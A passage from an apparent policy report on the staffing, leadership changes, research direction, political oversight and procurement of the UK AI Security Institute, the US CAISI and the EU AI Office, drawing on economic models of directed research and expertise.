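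Many government scientists and engineers worked in their own hierarchy, parallel to that of the generalist administrators who handled policy and money. The specialists had limited access to senior management, partly, the committee thought, because many of them knew only their own field and had no training in managing people or budgets. It wanted Britain to produce more people like the graduates of France's École polytechnique, who were skilled both in a technical field and as administrators. One member, Lord Simey, entered a reservation on the chapter that made these criticisms.

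AISI's chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, partly resembles the kind of administrator the committee had in mind, but he has also directed research. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he joined the Fast Stream, the civil service's graduate scheme, and worked on Covid and on housing Ukrainian refugees. In 2023 he became head of safety in the taskforce that turned into AISI. He later set the institute's research strategy and led its technical teams as deputy director of its research unit.

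By 2026, however, Burnikell had worked on the same subject for three years, while many of the specialists around him had two-year appointments. In Fulton's day the generalists moved on and the specialists stayed, but the reverse can happen at AISI. A career official there may therefore know more than a new researcher about what the institute tried two years ago and why it stopped.

Grama and Thomas of the Institute for Government, a think tank, argue that policy work is itself a specialism and that the civil service should teach it as one. They also want officials to know more about their subjects and to change jobs less often. Turnover is highest at senior levels, where it prevents officials from building relationships with outside experts. Some movement is still useful. They cite Aaron Maniam of the Blavatnik School of Government, who pointed out that it discourages officials from defending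 their own unit's turf.

AISI began with the opposite bias to the one Fulton criticised. In the progress report *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) gave AISI's main performance measure as its team's total years of experience in frontier AI, which had risen from 150 to 168 between November and January. This was a sensible measure when the government had hardly any people with that experience. But neither a microbiologist with 20 years in a high-security laboratory nor an official who knew how to get a decision from the Treasury would have added to the total.

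### Staff numbers

Published figures for AISI's size vary because they count different people. Hogarth reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The autumn 2025 figure of about 250 covers all staff, of whom only about 90 were technical. DSIT reported over 100 technical staff in its annual report for 2025 to 2026. AISI gives the same figure on its website, where it lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately.

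The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI had "roughly 100 employees" from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It probably counted only technical staff, since a fall in total staff from 250 to 100 would have made news. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, about a strategist leaving AISI in 2026, describes AISI's growth from dozens to "hundreds of staff".

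If the proportions of autumn 2025 still hold, more than half of AISI's staff are not technical. The institute also negotiates access to models, briefs ministers, awards grants and works with foreign governments, so this is not necessarily a sign of bureaucratic bloat. The published figures do not define "technical", so a biosecurity expert who never writes code could be counted either way.

The EU AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, who gave the figures in answer to a question from a Polish member of the European Parliament. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, the member had asked how many officials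 worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. The office can also draw on the EU's cybersecurity agency and on a cybersecurity unit elsewhere in the Commission.

NIST says CAISI's staff include software engineers, AI researchers, cybersecurity and biosecurity experts, and measurement scientists, but gives no total. Five of its six teams do technical work. The sixth manages agreements with companies and universities, writes guidelines and coordinates with NIST's standards staff. CAISI is smaller than AISI. The New York Times put its funding for 2026 at about $10 million, while AISI has £66 million a year. Because of its size, CAISI probably leaves much of its administration to NIST, which saves money but gives it less control over how quickly that work gets done.

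### Working together at AISI

*Reflections on AISI*, which Geoffrey Irving wrote in 2026 as he prepared to leave, is the fullest account by a researcher of working in such a mixed group. Irving had led a safety team at Google DeepMind before becoming a research director at AISI and later its chief scientist. He wrote that some of his favourite experiences there were meetings in which experts in machine learning, law, policy and the civil service worked out together how the government should deal with AI.

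In his first few days, officials asked him to help get the technical details right in the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. Such work needs both professions, because a diplomat may not notice that a sentence about "testing" is meaningless, and a researcher may not know which words a company's lawyers will refuse to sign.

Irving's job broadened during his time at AISI. At first about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The other 20% ranged from the statistics of evaluations to forecasts of AI progress. By the end he spent about 20% on alignment and spread the rest across most of AISI's research teams.

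This is close to what the Fulton Committee wanted for specialists, but an institute that hires a leading alignment researcher and then uses him mostly as a general adviser gets less alignment research from him. Irving didn't present this as a loss. When he left DeepMind, he had expected to give up technical research for policy, because he thought most of the safety work he cared about fitted better inside a company. He later decided that this view was mistaken. He argued that researchers inside AI companies tend to pursue a narrow range of strategies, and that independent groups can try others. In his view, some of AISI's work is good because it happens inside government, and some is good simply because AISI is an independent research organisation full of talented people.

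Irving also thought that friction with the rest of government had eased in many ways, because people who get results by doing things differently tend to get more freedom. He was well placed to know, but he was also a senior figure encouraging others to apply for his job. Peter Wallich, a former AISI risk adviser, described more persistent problems in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Rigid promotion structures frustrate people, and the residence requirements for vetting can keep experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. Meetings between researchers and officials are less useful if the person who ran the test cannot attend. Both accounts may be accurate, since a chief scientist would feel these constraints less than a junior researcher from abroad.

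Jade Leung combined these professions in her own career. She led OpenAI's governance team before becoming AISI's chief technology officer, and in August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Through her, the people testing models had unusually direct access to the prime minister, but AISI no longer had her full attention, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* noted.

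The two jobs could also conflict. When Leung gave them up in September 2026 for personal reasons, the AI minister thanked her for building AISI, but also for an AI deal with Ukraine and for establishing AI Growth Zones, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). An adviser who promotes investment in AI has some reason to hope that the institute's tests turn out well. There is no sign that this affected any finding, but a company or a critic could ask whether it did. Her departure also left two posts to fill at once, and the Cabinet Office described both as full-time. She stayed on as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to a new AI taskforce at the centre of government.

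Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in autumn 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer expected his appointment to confirm AISI's focus on national security and strengthen its ties to the intelligence agencies. His intelligence experience is valuable to AISI because its tests on weapons and cyberattacks rely on secret knowledge. Beaumont had also run an AI research laboratory, so his background was not purely bureaucratic. But intelligence agencies share information only with those who need it, which conflicts with Merton's norm that findings are owned in common. AISI confirmed Beaumont's appointment only after Transformer asked about it, the month after he started.

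He returned to GCHQ in August 2026. His successor was Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped to set up the institute (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). AISI therefore had three directors within about a year, and lost its chief technology officer and chief scientist at around the same time. Although most of these people were far from amateurs, the Fulton Committee's complaint about short postings applies here.

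AISI also teaches other civil servants through a course on frontier AI, which Wallich and a colleague developed. It has reached over 400 of the more than half a million people in the civil service, but attendance does not show how much they learned. Still, a few hundred officials who can tell a sound evaluation from a poor one could make a difference if they work in the right departments, and researchers would spend less time explaining the basics in meetings.

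### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In March 2024 VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that staff at NIST were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior post at the new US AI Safety Institute. Christiano was a prominent alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. The post was not a political one, but according to VentureBeat the choice came directly from the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo.

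Christiano had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future. Staff reportedly feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that the department had rushed him through hiring without anyone knowing.

The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, so it is hard to judge how widespread the discontent was. In April, Ars Technica looked for public statements by NIST staff who might be considering resignation and found none. The Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, so the lack of confirmation is little evidence for or against a revolt.

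On 16 April Raimondo went ahead and named Christiano head of AI safety, along with four other appointees (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, welcomed them as people who would help establish "the measurement science" behind safe AI, a phrase that may have reassured her scientists.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, offered VentureBeat an explanation based on scientific standards. He said that NIST's work had always been methodical and well grounded, and that the institute was now trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks" from general-purpose models. This does differ from work that meets NIST's standard of traceability, in which a documented chain of calibrations links a measurement to an agreed reference, as a shop's scales link back to the kilogram.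 There is no agreed reference for an AI model's ability to help build a weapon, and a scientist used to traceable measurements could reasonably worry about publishing numbers without one. Yet none of the objections that VentureBeat reported was about Christiano's methods.

Simple resistance to outsiders also explains little. Raimondo's other appointees included Mark Latonero, who came from the White House, but the reported complaints were only about Christiano. This is weak evidence, because VentureBeat published its story a month before she announced the other appointees.

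Fear of ideological capture fits the reported words best. NIST had reason to be sensitive about this because, in December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee had criticised the agency for planning AI safety grants without announcing a competition. Their concern centred on a possible grant to RAND, a think tank that VentureBeat also linked to effective altruism. Critics of the movement argued that its focus on future catastrophe distracts from risks that people can already measure, such as bias and misinformation.

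Under Merton's norm of universalism, a scientist's affiliations should not count against a result that others can check. Affiliations matter more in choosing someone to run a programme, because if a head of AI safety neglects a risk, there may be no result for peers to check. In this case, though, President Biden's executive order on AI had already set much of the institute's agenda. It directed the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Kaushik considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. Objections to those priorities therefore applied more to the president's order than to Christiano's appointment.

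In a reversal of the usual roles, the agency's own staff reportedly objected to the speed of the hiring, while political leaders wanted it. Kaushik was sympathetic to NIST's scientists, but he also wrote that quick hiring should be celebrated and that the order's deadlines required it. A visible assessment against published criteria would have taken longer, but it would have given Christiano a good answer to anyone who thought he got the job through friends.

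Two years later, political leaders objected this time to a researcher's associations. In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost his job as director of the American center after four days, according to a letter to the Commerce Secretary from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026). The White House had Burns removed after realising where he had worked, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. The administration was then in a legal battle with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A researcher cannot remove a tie created by past employment, whereas Hogarth could answer doubts about his own ties to Anthropic by selling his shares.

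## Who sets the research agenda

Politicians who choose an institute's director also influence what it studies. They can influence its research more directly by giving it a list of tasks, changing its remit or moving it closer to their own offices. The American and British governments have done most of these things since 2025. Economists have studied when funders should also direct research in other settings, and their work helps in judging these decisions.

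### When it pays to direct researchers

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, compared universities, where scientists choose their own projects and methods, with companies, where managers choose them. They assumed that scientists value this freedom and will accept lower pay if an employer guarantees it.

Suppose a sponsor wants a researcher to pursue a line of work that has a chance *p* of success and is worth *V* if it succeeds. A free researcher costs *R* and prefers the sponsor's line with probability *a*. Otherwise they work on something else, which is worthless in the simplest version of the model. A directed researcher always works on the sponsor's line, but when they would have chosen differently, they dislike it as much as losing *z* in pay. Nobody knows at the time of hiring which line the researcher will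 prefer, so a directed researcher demands *R* plus the average cost of this dislike, (1 − *a*)*z*.

The sponsor's expected gain, after pay, is therefore:

- with a free researcher, *apV* − *R*
- with a directed researcher, *pV* − *R* − (1 − *a*)*z*

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves (1 − *a*)(*pV* − *z*), so direction is better whenever *pV* exceeds *z*. The wage *R* cancels out, and *a* affects only the size of the difference. If the researcher would have chosen the sponsor's line anyway, direction changes nothing. Otherwise, direction gains the sponsor *pV* and costs *z*.

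Take *p* = 0.1 and *z* = 20, and for illustration let *a* = 0.5 and *R* = 1.

| Value of success (*V*) | Gain with a free researcher | Gain with a directed researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 10 − 11 = −1 |
| 500 | 25 − 1 = 24 | 50 − 11 = 39 |

When success is worth 100, the sponsor should leave the researcher alone, because the expected value of direction is 10 and the researcher's dislike of it counts for 20. When success is worth 500, the expected value is 50, so direction is the better choice. The two options are equally good when success is worth 200.

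A sponsor may do best to leave a project free early on and direct it later. Suppose the project worth 500 needs two successful stages, each with a 10% chance of success. If the first stage succeeds, the sponsor will direct the second, which is worth 39, as in the table. A 10% chance of reaching that second stage is worth 3.9. That is far below 20, so the sponsor should leave the first stage free, gaining 0.95 on average instead of losing 7.1 by directing it. Aghion and colleagues proved that in their model a free stage should never follow a directed one, even if the chance of success varies between stages.

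In an AI safety institute, testing a model that a company will release next week resembles late-stage research, because the method exists and the results have an immediate use, while alignment research resembles early-stage research. By this reasoning, a manager should assign people to the testing but let the alignment researchers choose their own work, even if both groups share an office.

The case for freedom is stronger if researchers' detours can open up new lines of research. In an extension of the model that allows for this, direction is better only if *pV* exceeds *z* plus the expected value of those lines. A 10% chance of opening four lines worth 100 each would raise the threshold from 20 to 60, and freedom would then be better even when *V* is 500. Aghion and colleagues cited suggestive evidence that companies neglect detours: Kaplan, Sensoy and Stromberg found that only one of 49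 venture-backed companies changed its core business. They conceded that this was hardly a sharp test.

At realistic rates of pay, most of the case for freedom depends on these detours. In the basic version, freedom is worth its cost only if *apV* exceeds *R*, and it beats direction only if *pV* is below *z*. Both can be true only if *az* exceeds *R*. The biologists in Stern's study got offers about a quarter lower from employers that allowed them freedom, so directed jobs paid about a third more. At that pay gap, *az* exceeds *R* only if *a* is above three quarters. Free researchers would have to choose the sponsor's line unprompted more than three times in four, and a sponsor whose researchers did so would have little reason to direct them. Aghion and colleagues answered a similar worry by arguing that pay data understate the benefit of freedom, because the data omit scientists who would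 refuse directed work at any salary and because companies must also pay supervisors.

The saving on pay depends on researchers believing that they will stay free to choose their own work. Once a researcher has accepted the lower wage, the sponsor can gain by breaking its promise of freedom. When *V* is 100, for example, directing the researcher raises the expected value of the work from 5 to 10 at no extra cost. Universities can make the promise credible because they offer tenure and their administrators gain little from intervening. A government department would find this much harder, since a minister can change a unit's tasks and may have strong political reasons to do so. An institute inside a department may therefore have to pay researchers extra for the risk of being directed, even if it never directs them.

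A boss also has to understand the work to direct it. In another extension, managers must spend effort to find out which line of research is the practical one, and until they do, the scientists effectively choose. Managers try harder to find out as the likely payoff grows, so control tightens towards the end of a project. An alignment researcher may have more real freedom under a minister who knows nothing about the subject than under a manager who used to work in it.

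### Why officials become experts

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked why an official would work to master a subject when other employers pay more and the government does not pay extra for expertise. In their model, a legislature cannot tell whether an official is a "zealot", who cares about policy, or a "slacker", who cares only about pay. The legislature decides how much discretion to allow, meaning how far the official may depart from its standing policy. The official decides whether to make the effort to become an expert, and later whether to leave for a better-paid job.

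A small example shows why the legislature might allow discretion. Suppose it wants an outcome of 0, the official wants an outcome of 1, and events will push the outcome up or down by 4. Without discretion, the outcome misses the legislature's target by 4. An expert official who can predict the push and adjust policy freely will always produce an outcome of 1, which misses the target by only 1. The legislature does better still if it caps the adjustment at 4, because the outcome is then either 0 or 1. Discretion doesn't help if the official has not become an expert, because then neither of them knows which way to adjust.

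In this model, slackers never become experts because they do not value discretion and they leave for higher pay. Zealots become experts if they expect to keep their jobs and to have enough discretion to use what they learn. Since people with no stake in policy have no reason to become experts, the legislature can have experts with strong opinions about policy or no experts at all, but not the neutral experts civil-service reformers had in mind.

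Expertise fails to develop if jobs are too insecure, pay is far below what others offer, learning is too burdensome, or the official and the legislature want very different things. It also fails if nearly all potential officials are zealots, because each can leave the work to the next one. The most important result for research bodies is that officials need both job security and discretion. They may not stay long enough to use their expertise if their jobs are insecure, and they have no use for it if they lack discretion.

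*Why Are Pandemics Ideological?* (Clark and Patty, 2020) used a related model to explain failures in emergencies. A government may adopt a policy it likes that drives experts away, and then respond badly to a later disaster. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) modelled agencies whose political overseers cannot commit to leaving them alone. They found that suitable pay and promotion rules can still lead motivated staff to acquire expertise and stay, but that the right rules depend heavily on whether the private sector values that expertise, as it plainly does in AI.

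### Where the models fit AI safety badly

Neither model includes a sponsor who would rather not know the answer. The sponsor in the first always gains when research succeeds, but a successful evaluation may show that a product the government is promoting is dangerous. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials use their knowledge to carry out policy themselves, and the legislature benefits from their accuracy. AISI and CAISI do not decide whether a company may release a model, so their expertise matters only if someone else acts on it. For their staff, discretion means choosing what to test and what to publish, which is much less appealing if nobody uses the results.

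The value of success is also much harder to estimate in AI safety than for the new drugs Aghion and colleagues had in mind. A company can forecast a drug's sales, but nobody knows what it is worth to prevent an accident that might never have happened. Two officials who put *V* at 100 and 500 will reach opposite conclusions about how to manage the same researcher, even if they agree on everything else.

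Aghion and colleagues gave driving a taxi as an example of a scientist's alternative job. An AI researcher's alternative is more often directed research at a company for several times the pay. The model also leaves out the belief in the mission that draws some people to AISI, whom Gailmard and Patty's category of "zealots" describes better.

Officials in Gailmard and Patty's model acquire expertise on the job that is worth less elsewhere, whereas most AI researchers arrive with theirs. The results still hold as long as some of the expertise is specific to the job, such as knowing how to work with secret information about weapons or how to get a minister to act on a test result. The model also requires that learning on the job does not raise outside pay so much that slackers, who have no strong views on policy, would do it for the money. Two years spent testing several companies' unreleased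 AI models might well do that. An institute could then attract slackers with expertise, which would help its neutrality, but they would leave as soon as the experience had raised their outside pay.

### Hierarchy, direction and interference

The models leave out unwelcome results, so they are little help in judging whether a politician has interfered with research. People often use "interference" for any order that a researcher dislikes, but it is better to separate three cases.

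Ordinary hierarchy means that managers assign staff, set deadlines and check drafts for mistakes, as they do in almost any organisation. Democratic direction means that elected politicians or their appointees decide which subjects receive public money. Interference with findings means changing, suppressing or dictating a result because someone dislikes it.

One way to tell priority-setting from interference is to ask whether the decision would have been the same if the results had pointed the other way. A minister who rules out research on biased AI models before it starts is setting priorities. Cancelling it after reading a draft that embarrasses a favoured company is interference, even if the stated reason is lack of money. An official who removes instructions for making a weapon from a report is doing neither, because the instructions would be dangerous whatever the report concluded.

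The distinction is less clear when politicians choose questions to get the answers they want. An institute that tested only foreign models could publish accurate results and still give the false impression that domestic models were safer. Appointing a director is another difficult case, because the director influences every later decision about what to test and how to report it. Democratic direction also has to be visible, since voters and legislators cannot hold anyone responsible for an order they do not know about.

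### A new mission for the American center

The Trump administration openly changed the American center's mission when it dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025. Craig Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director, told NIST's advisory committee that the center would stay within the agency and work with industry on testing and on joint research into "harnessing and securing" commercial AI (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*).

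Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while ensuring that AI systems met national security standards (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An organisation that must both enhance and test a product has a reason to test it leniently. But NIST's measurement work has long served industry, and an elected government is entitled to prefer a body that helps companies over one that restrains them.

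The center's mission changed less than its new name suggested. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the center who said it was still testing and researching frontier models in July 2026, as it had since the Biden administration. Paul Christiano, whose appointment had reportedly angered NIST staff in 2024, was still its head of AI safety. The center has teams for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological risks, which the Biden administration also prioritized, and its Frontier Assessment team studies both American and foreign models, according to NIST.

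CAISI's researchers have limited control over their agenda. NIST describes the center as "a startup within government" that takes on ambitious projects, but President Trump's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks. They cover measurement science, voluntary standards, security research, national security evaluations, coordination between agencies and analysis of global competition. Splitting the center's $10 million budget evenly would leave less than $600,000 for each. The tasks differ in size, and researchers can probably choose their methods for most of them. Even so, a team with that many assignments has little time for the unplanned work that makes free research valuable.

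The second renaming, in autumn 2026, gave the center its third name in under three years but seems to have changed almost nothing in its work. NIST replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, throughout its description of the center's teams, and called the seventeen tasks "as important as ever". Staff had to explain to companies and foreign partners that the center was still the same organisation, which was a nuisance but didn't threaten anyone's findings.

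### Burns, Fall and the vacant director's post

The changes of director unsettled the center more. Accounts differ on whether Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, ever took up the post before losing it in April 2026. Mitchell reported in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the Commerce Department had picked Burns but chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. A department official thanked Burns for his "willingness to serve", which suggests that he had not yet served. The site also corrected its original statement that Burns would leave the center.

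Other accounts describe Burns as a director who lost his job. Transformer wrote that the White House stepped in to remove him four days into his tenure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a director "hired and then fired within days". MeriTalk counted him as the first of two directors to resign within three months.

The accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because a new employee is usually still onboarding in the first week. Most of the accounts support the view that Burns had started work. The department had an interest in the milder version, in which it changed its mind about a candidate, because dismissing a director over a former employer looks worse.

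Either way, the decision was about a person, not a finding. Politicians may legitimately choose who leads a body that carries out their policy, and it would be reasonable to keep someone with a current financial interest in Anthropic away from decisions about the company. Past employment is a weaker reason. It was also an awkward one for this administration, given reports, noted by Mitchell, that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk.

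The removal could still affect later findings, because a director who knows that a link to an unpopular company can end a career may hesitate to publish a result that favours that company. There is no evidence that this has happened. In Gailmard and Patty's terms, the more certain damage is to job security, because an expert who could be removed after four days has little reason to learn how the agency works.

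Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July 2026, after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. In its April statement, as quoted by Mitchell, the Commerce Department had presented Fall as the center's next director and praised his scientific leadership, but had not mentioned a time limit. The official may have been telling the truth, but a department might also say this to make a sudden departure look planned.

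NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head three weeks after being sworn in to his main job. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November, according to ABC News. A vacancy this long does not necessarily mean political interference. The EU AI Office left senior posts empty for months under a different system, and AISI had three directors within about a year. But the American center's staff had a part-time head when they most needed someone to argue for their views, because the government was deciding how to test frontier models.

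### Reporting to the White House

The center's researchers had some freedom to investigate, but nobody was obliged to consider their findings. Earlier, in June 2026, the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The center seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. According to Transformer, these evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

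In October the White House planned to move three senior officials from the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

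In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's leaders and staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not name. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The request may be part of the October plan or a wider version of it. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Formally, the center reports directly to the NIST director, according to NIST's description from the end of September.

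Critics see this as a loss of independence. They worry that, to please the technology industry, the White House could tone down or suppress findings on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

The informality is itself a problem. An unwritten duty to report to the White House resembles the vague personal commissions that Weber contrasted with bureaucracy. If an adviser phones a tester to ask for a report to be delayed, there may be no record of who asked or why. NIST's director would also remain formally responsible for work that someone else was partly directing.

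Others told the Associated Press that closer ties could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The export control episode supports the claim about prominence. A tester who briefs the president's advisers before they decide is more likely to be heard than one whose report must first pass through NIST and the Commerce Department. In Britain, Jade Leung advised the prime minister while she was AISI's chief technology officer, and Transformer judged that AISI had more influence across government than its American counterpart.

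The argument about money is weaker, because Congress decides how much the center gets. The White House can ask for more and find smaller sums elsewhere. In July, Transformer reported that a House spending limit of $20 million had blocked an attempt to authorise more. Changing whom the staff report to would not lift that limit.

More influence also depends on a stable White House office to report to. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, had coordinated AI policy across the departments for about eight months, but she had left that post by the time The Information published *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. In October Trump gave the job of coordinating AI policy to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, so the center's officials could end up answering to Kratsios and Cairncross while Clayton made the important decisions.

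The center could gain influence and lose independence at the same time. The administration stopped it from publishing its assessments months before the November request, so its silence since June is not good evidence for either view of that request. However, Lutnick had already invited the White House officials to help manage the center when the administration stopped publication. Better evidence would be a published assessment that embarrassed a company close to the administration, or staff accounts of pressure to change an assessment.

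### From safety to security in Britain

Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, four months before the Americans renamed theirs. Peter Kyle, the science secretary in charge of DSIT, told Parliament that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Other parts of DSIT dealt with those subjects, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme that supports ways to reduce bias in AI systems.

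Kyle presented the new name as a better description of priorities the team had always had, which was only partly right. Bias and discrimination were never the institute's main concern, and most of its published work was about more dangerous capabilities. But its 2023 founding document had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the effects on society that it meant to evaluate. The announcement therefore narrowed its official scope, and a researcher who had joined to study discrimination would now have had to do so elsewhere.

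The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained closer links with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle promised the institute would test models from any country, whether or not their developers release them openly.

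Kyle explicitly kept the institute's concern broader than the use of AI by criminals and hostile states, although the word "security" might suggest a narrower focus. He cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to argue that the government must also consider risks from the models themselves. This left room for research on alignment and control, which the institute later expanded. Kyle could easily have left the passage out, which suggests that he did not want to end that work.

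This was democratic direction, because Kyle announced it to Parliament under his own name, gave reasons that others could dispute and moved a subject to a different part of government. Nobody has shown that he did so to suppress a result. He may have had diplomatic motives, since the Trump administration was hostile to anything that looked like policing speech and AISI depends on American companies for access to models, but choosing a remit that protects this access is a normal political judgement.

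The institute had already been through a change of government. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created it, and after taking office in July 2024, Labour kept it in the same department, with Ian Hogarth as chair and voluntary testing as its method. Geoffrey Irving and Nate Burnikell, who led much of its research, worked there before the election and long after it. Kyle described its priorities as unchanged, giving his political opponents' institute more credit for continuity than new ministers usually do.

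The comparison with the United States is not quite fair, because Labour had also called for action on AI risks and did not object to the institute's purpose, whereas Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI policy and revoked the executive order behind much of the American center's agenda. Both countries continued to test for dangerous capabilities, probably because politicians on both sides saw this as a matter of national security. It is less clear how well either institute could protect research that a new government disliked.

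The British institute's move to the Cabinet Office creates some of the same risk as the American arrangement, because officials who work near the prime minister may quickly learn which results are unwelcome. But the government announced the move as a change in departmental responsibilities, so members of Parliament know which minister to question about the institute.

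## Budgets, procurement and computing

Members of Parliament can also question how an institute spends its money. The Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI, called itself a start-up but added in its first progress report (2023) that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". Its spending went through DSIT's accounts and was subject to the Treasury's usual controls. DSIT's permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, was the accounting officer. The prime minister's support may have made officials work faster, but they still had to complete every step.

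### One purchase in London

In autumn 2024 AISI wanted to add many outside tests to its collection. It planned to pay for them from a special fund and needed a company to run the fund. For a purchase like this, officials first write a business case setting out the need, the cost and the alternatives. Someone with authority over the budget then approves the spending. A department can approve many purchases itself but must ask the Treasury about any that are very large, novel or contentious. Paying outsiders to test whether a chatbot can help someone build a weapon could easily count as novel and contentious.

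DSIT then invited bids through a dynamic purchasing system, a standing list of suppliers that have already passed basic checks, because an open tender can take months. Bidding closed on 9 October 2024. Twelve days later a small company called Smarter Society won the £2.3 million contract, according to a notice DSIT (2025) published a year afterwards.

The contract ran only until 31 March 2025, the end of the government's financial year, after which departments often cannot keep unspent money. The company had a little over five months to run a fund for tests that nobody had yet chosen, and a slow approval would have left it even less time. The notice does not give dates for the business case or the approval, so the full wait was longer than twelve days.

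Audit is the last stage. The National Audit Office examines each department's annual accounts for Parliament, and within DSIT an audit and risk committee advised the accounting officer. DSIT published its accounts for 2025 to 2026 in July 2026, more than three months after the year ended. An audit that late can discourage waste but usually can't stop a bad purchase.

Skipping the competition does not necessarily save time. In January 2024 AISI bought a cyber evaluation for £293,151 by direct award, meaning it chose the supplier without competition. The UK government (2024) gave a closing date of 15 January and a start date of 1 February, 17 days later. Two contracts are weak evidence, but a list of approved suppliers may remove much of the delay that people blame on competition.

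### Buying capacity in advance

AISI can also avoid a new tender for every experiment by buying capacity in advance and letting researchers design each study later, around whichever models matter at the time. In August 2025 it signed a £5 million contract with Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. DSIT (2025) expected about 20 uplift studies, each with an average of 200 people for around four hours, or about 16,000 hours in total. The contract also covers 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people, most with about 1,000 participants.

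A month earlier AISI had signed another £5 million contract, for research and evaluations on cyberattacks and on AI systems that act autonomously. Eighteen suppliers bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized, and Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, won. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%. For the Prolific contract, which drew two bids, DSIT listed price as the only criterion. The difference makes sense because an hour of a volunteer's time is a fairly standard product, whereas a badly designed evaluation is worthless even if it is cheap.

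Consultants are another quick source of capacity. In December 2024 AISI hired Capgemini, a large consultancy, as a "Strategic Business Partner" because it wanted flexibility and pace (DSIT, 2025). The contract was worth £1.875 million and ran for just over three months, until 31 March. That would have paid about 13 people AISI's top technical salary for a year, before pension costs. This is a high price for speed, though the department could let the consultants go when the contract ended.

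Grants leave researchers more freedom, because they propose the work themselves instead of meeting a department's specification. When AISI opened a grant fund on 5 March 2025, DSIT promised to announce the successful projects within 12 weeks. That is much longer than the 12 days it took to choose Smarter Society, but the 12 weeks included time for applicants to write their proposals.

### The EU's safety tender

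The EU AI Office used a full public tender to find outside help with enforcing the AI Act. The call for tenders, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divided the work into six lots so that specialists could bid for the parts they knew. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total value at €9,080,000, and a LessWrong post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gave values for the first four lots.

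| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
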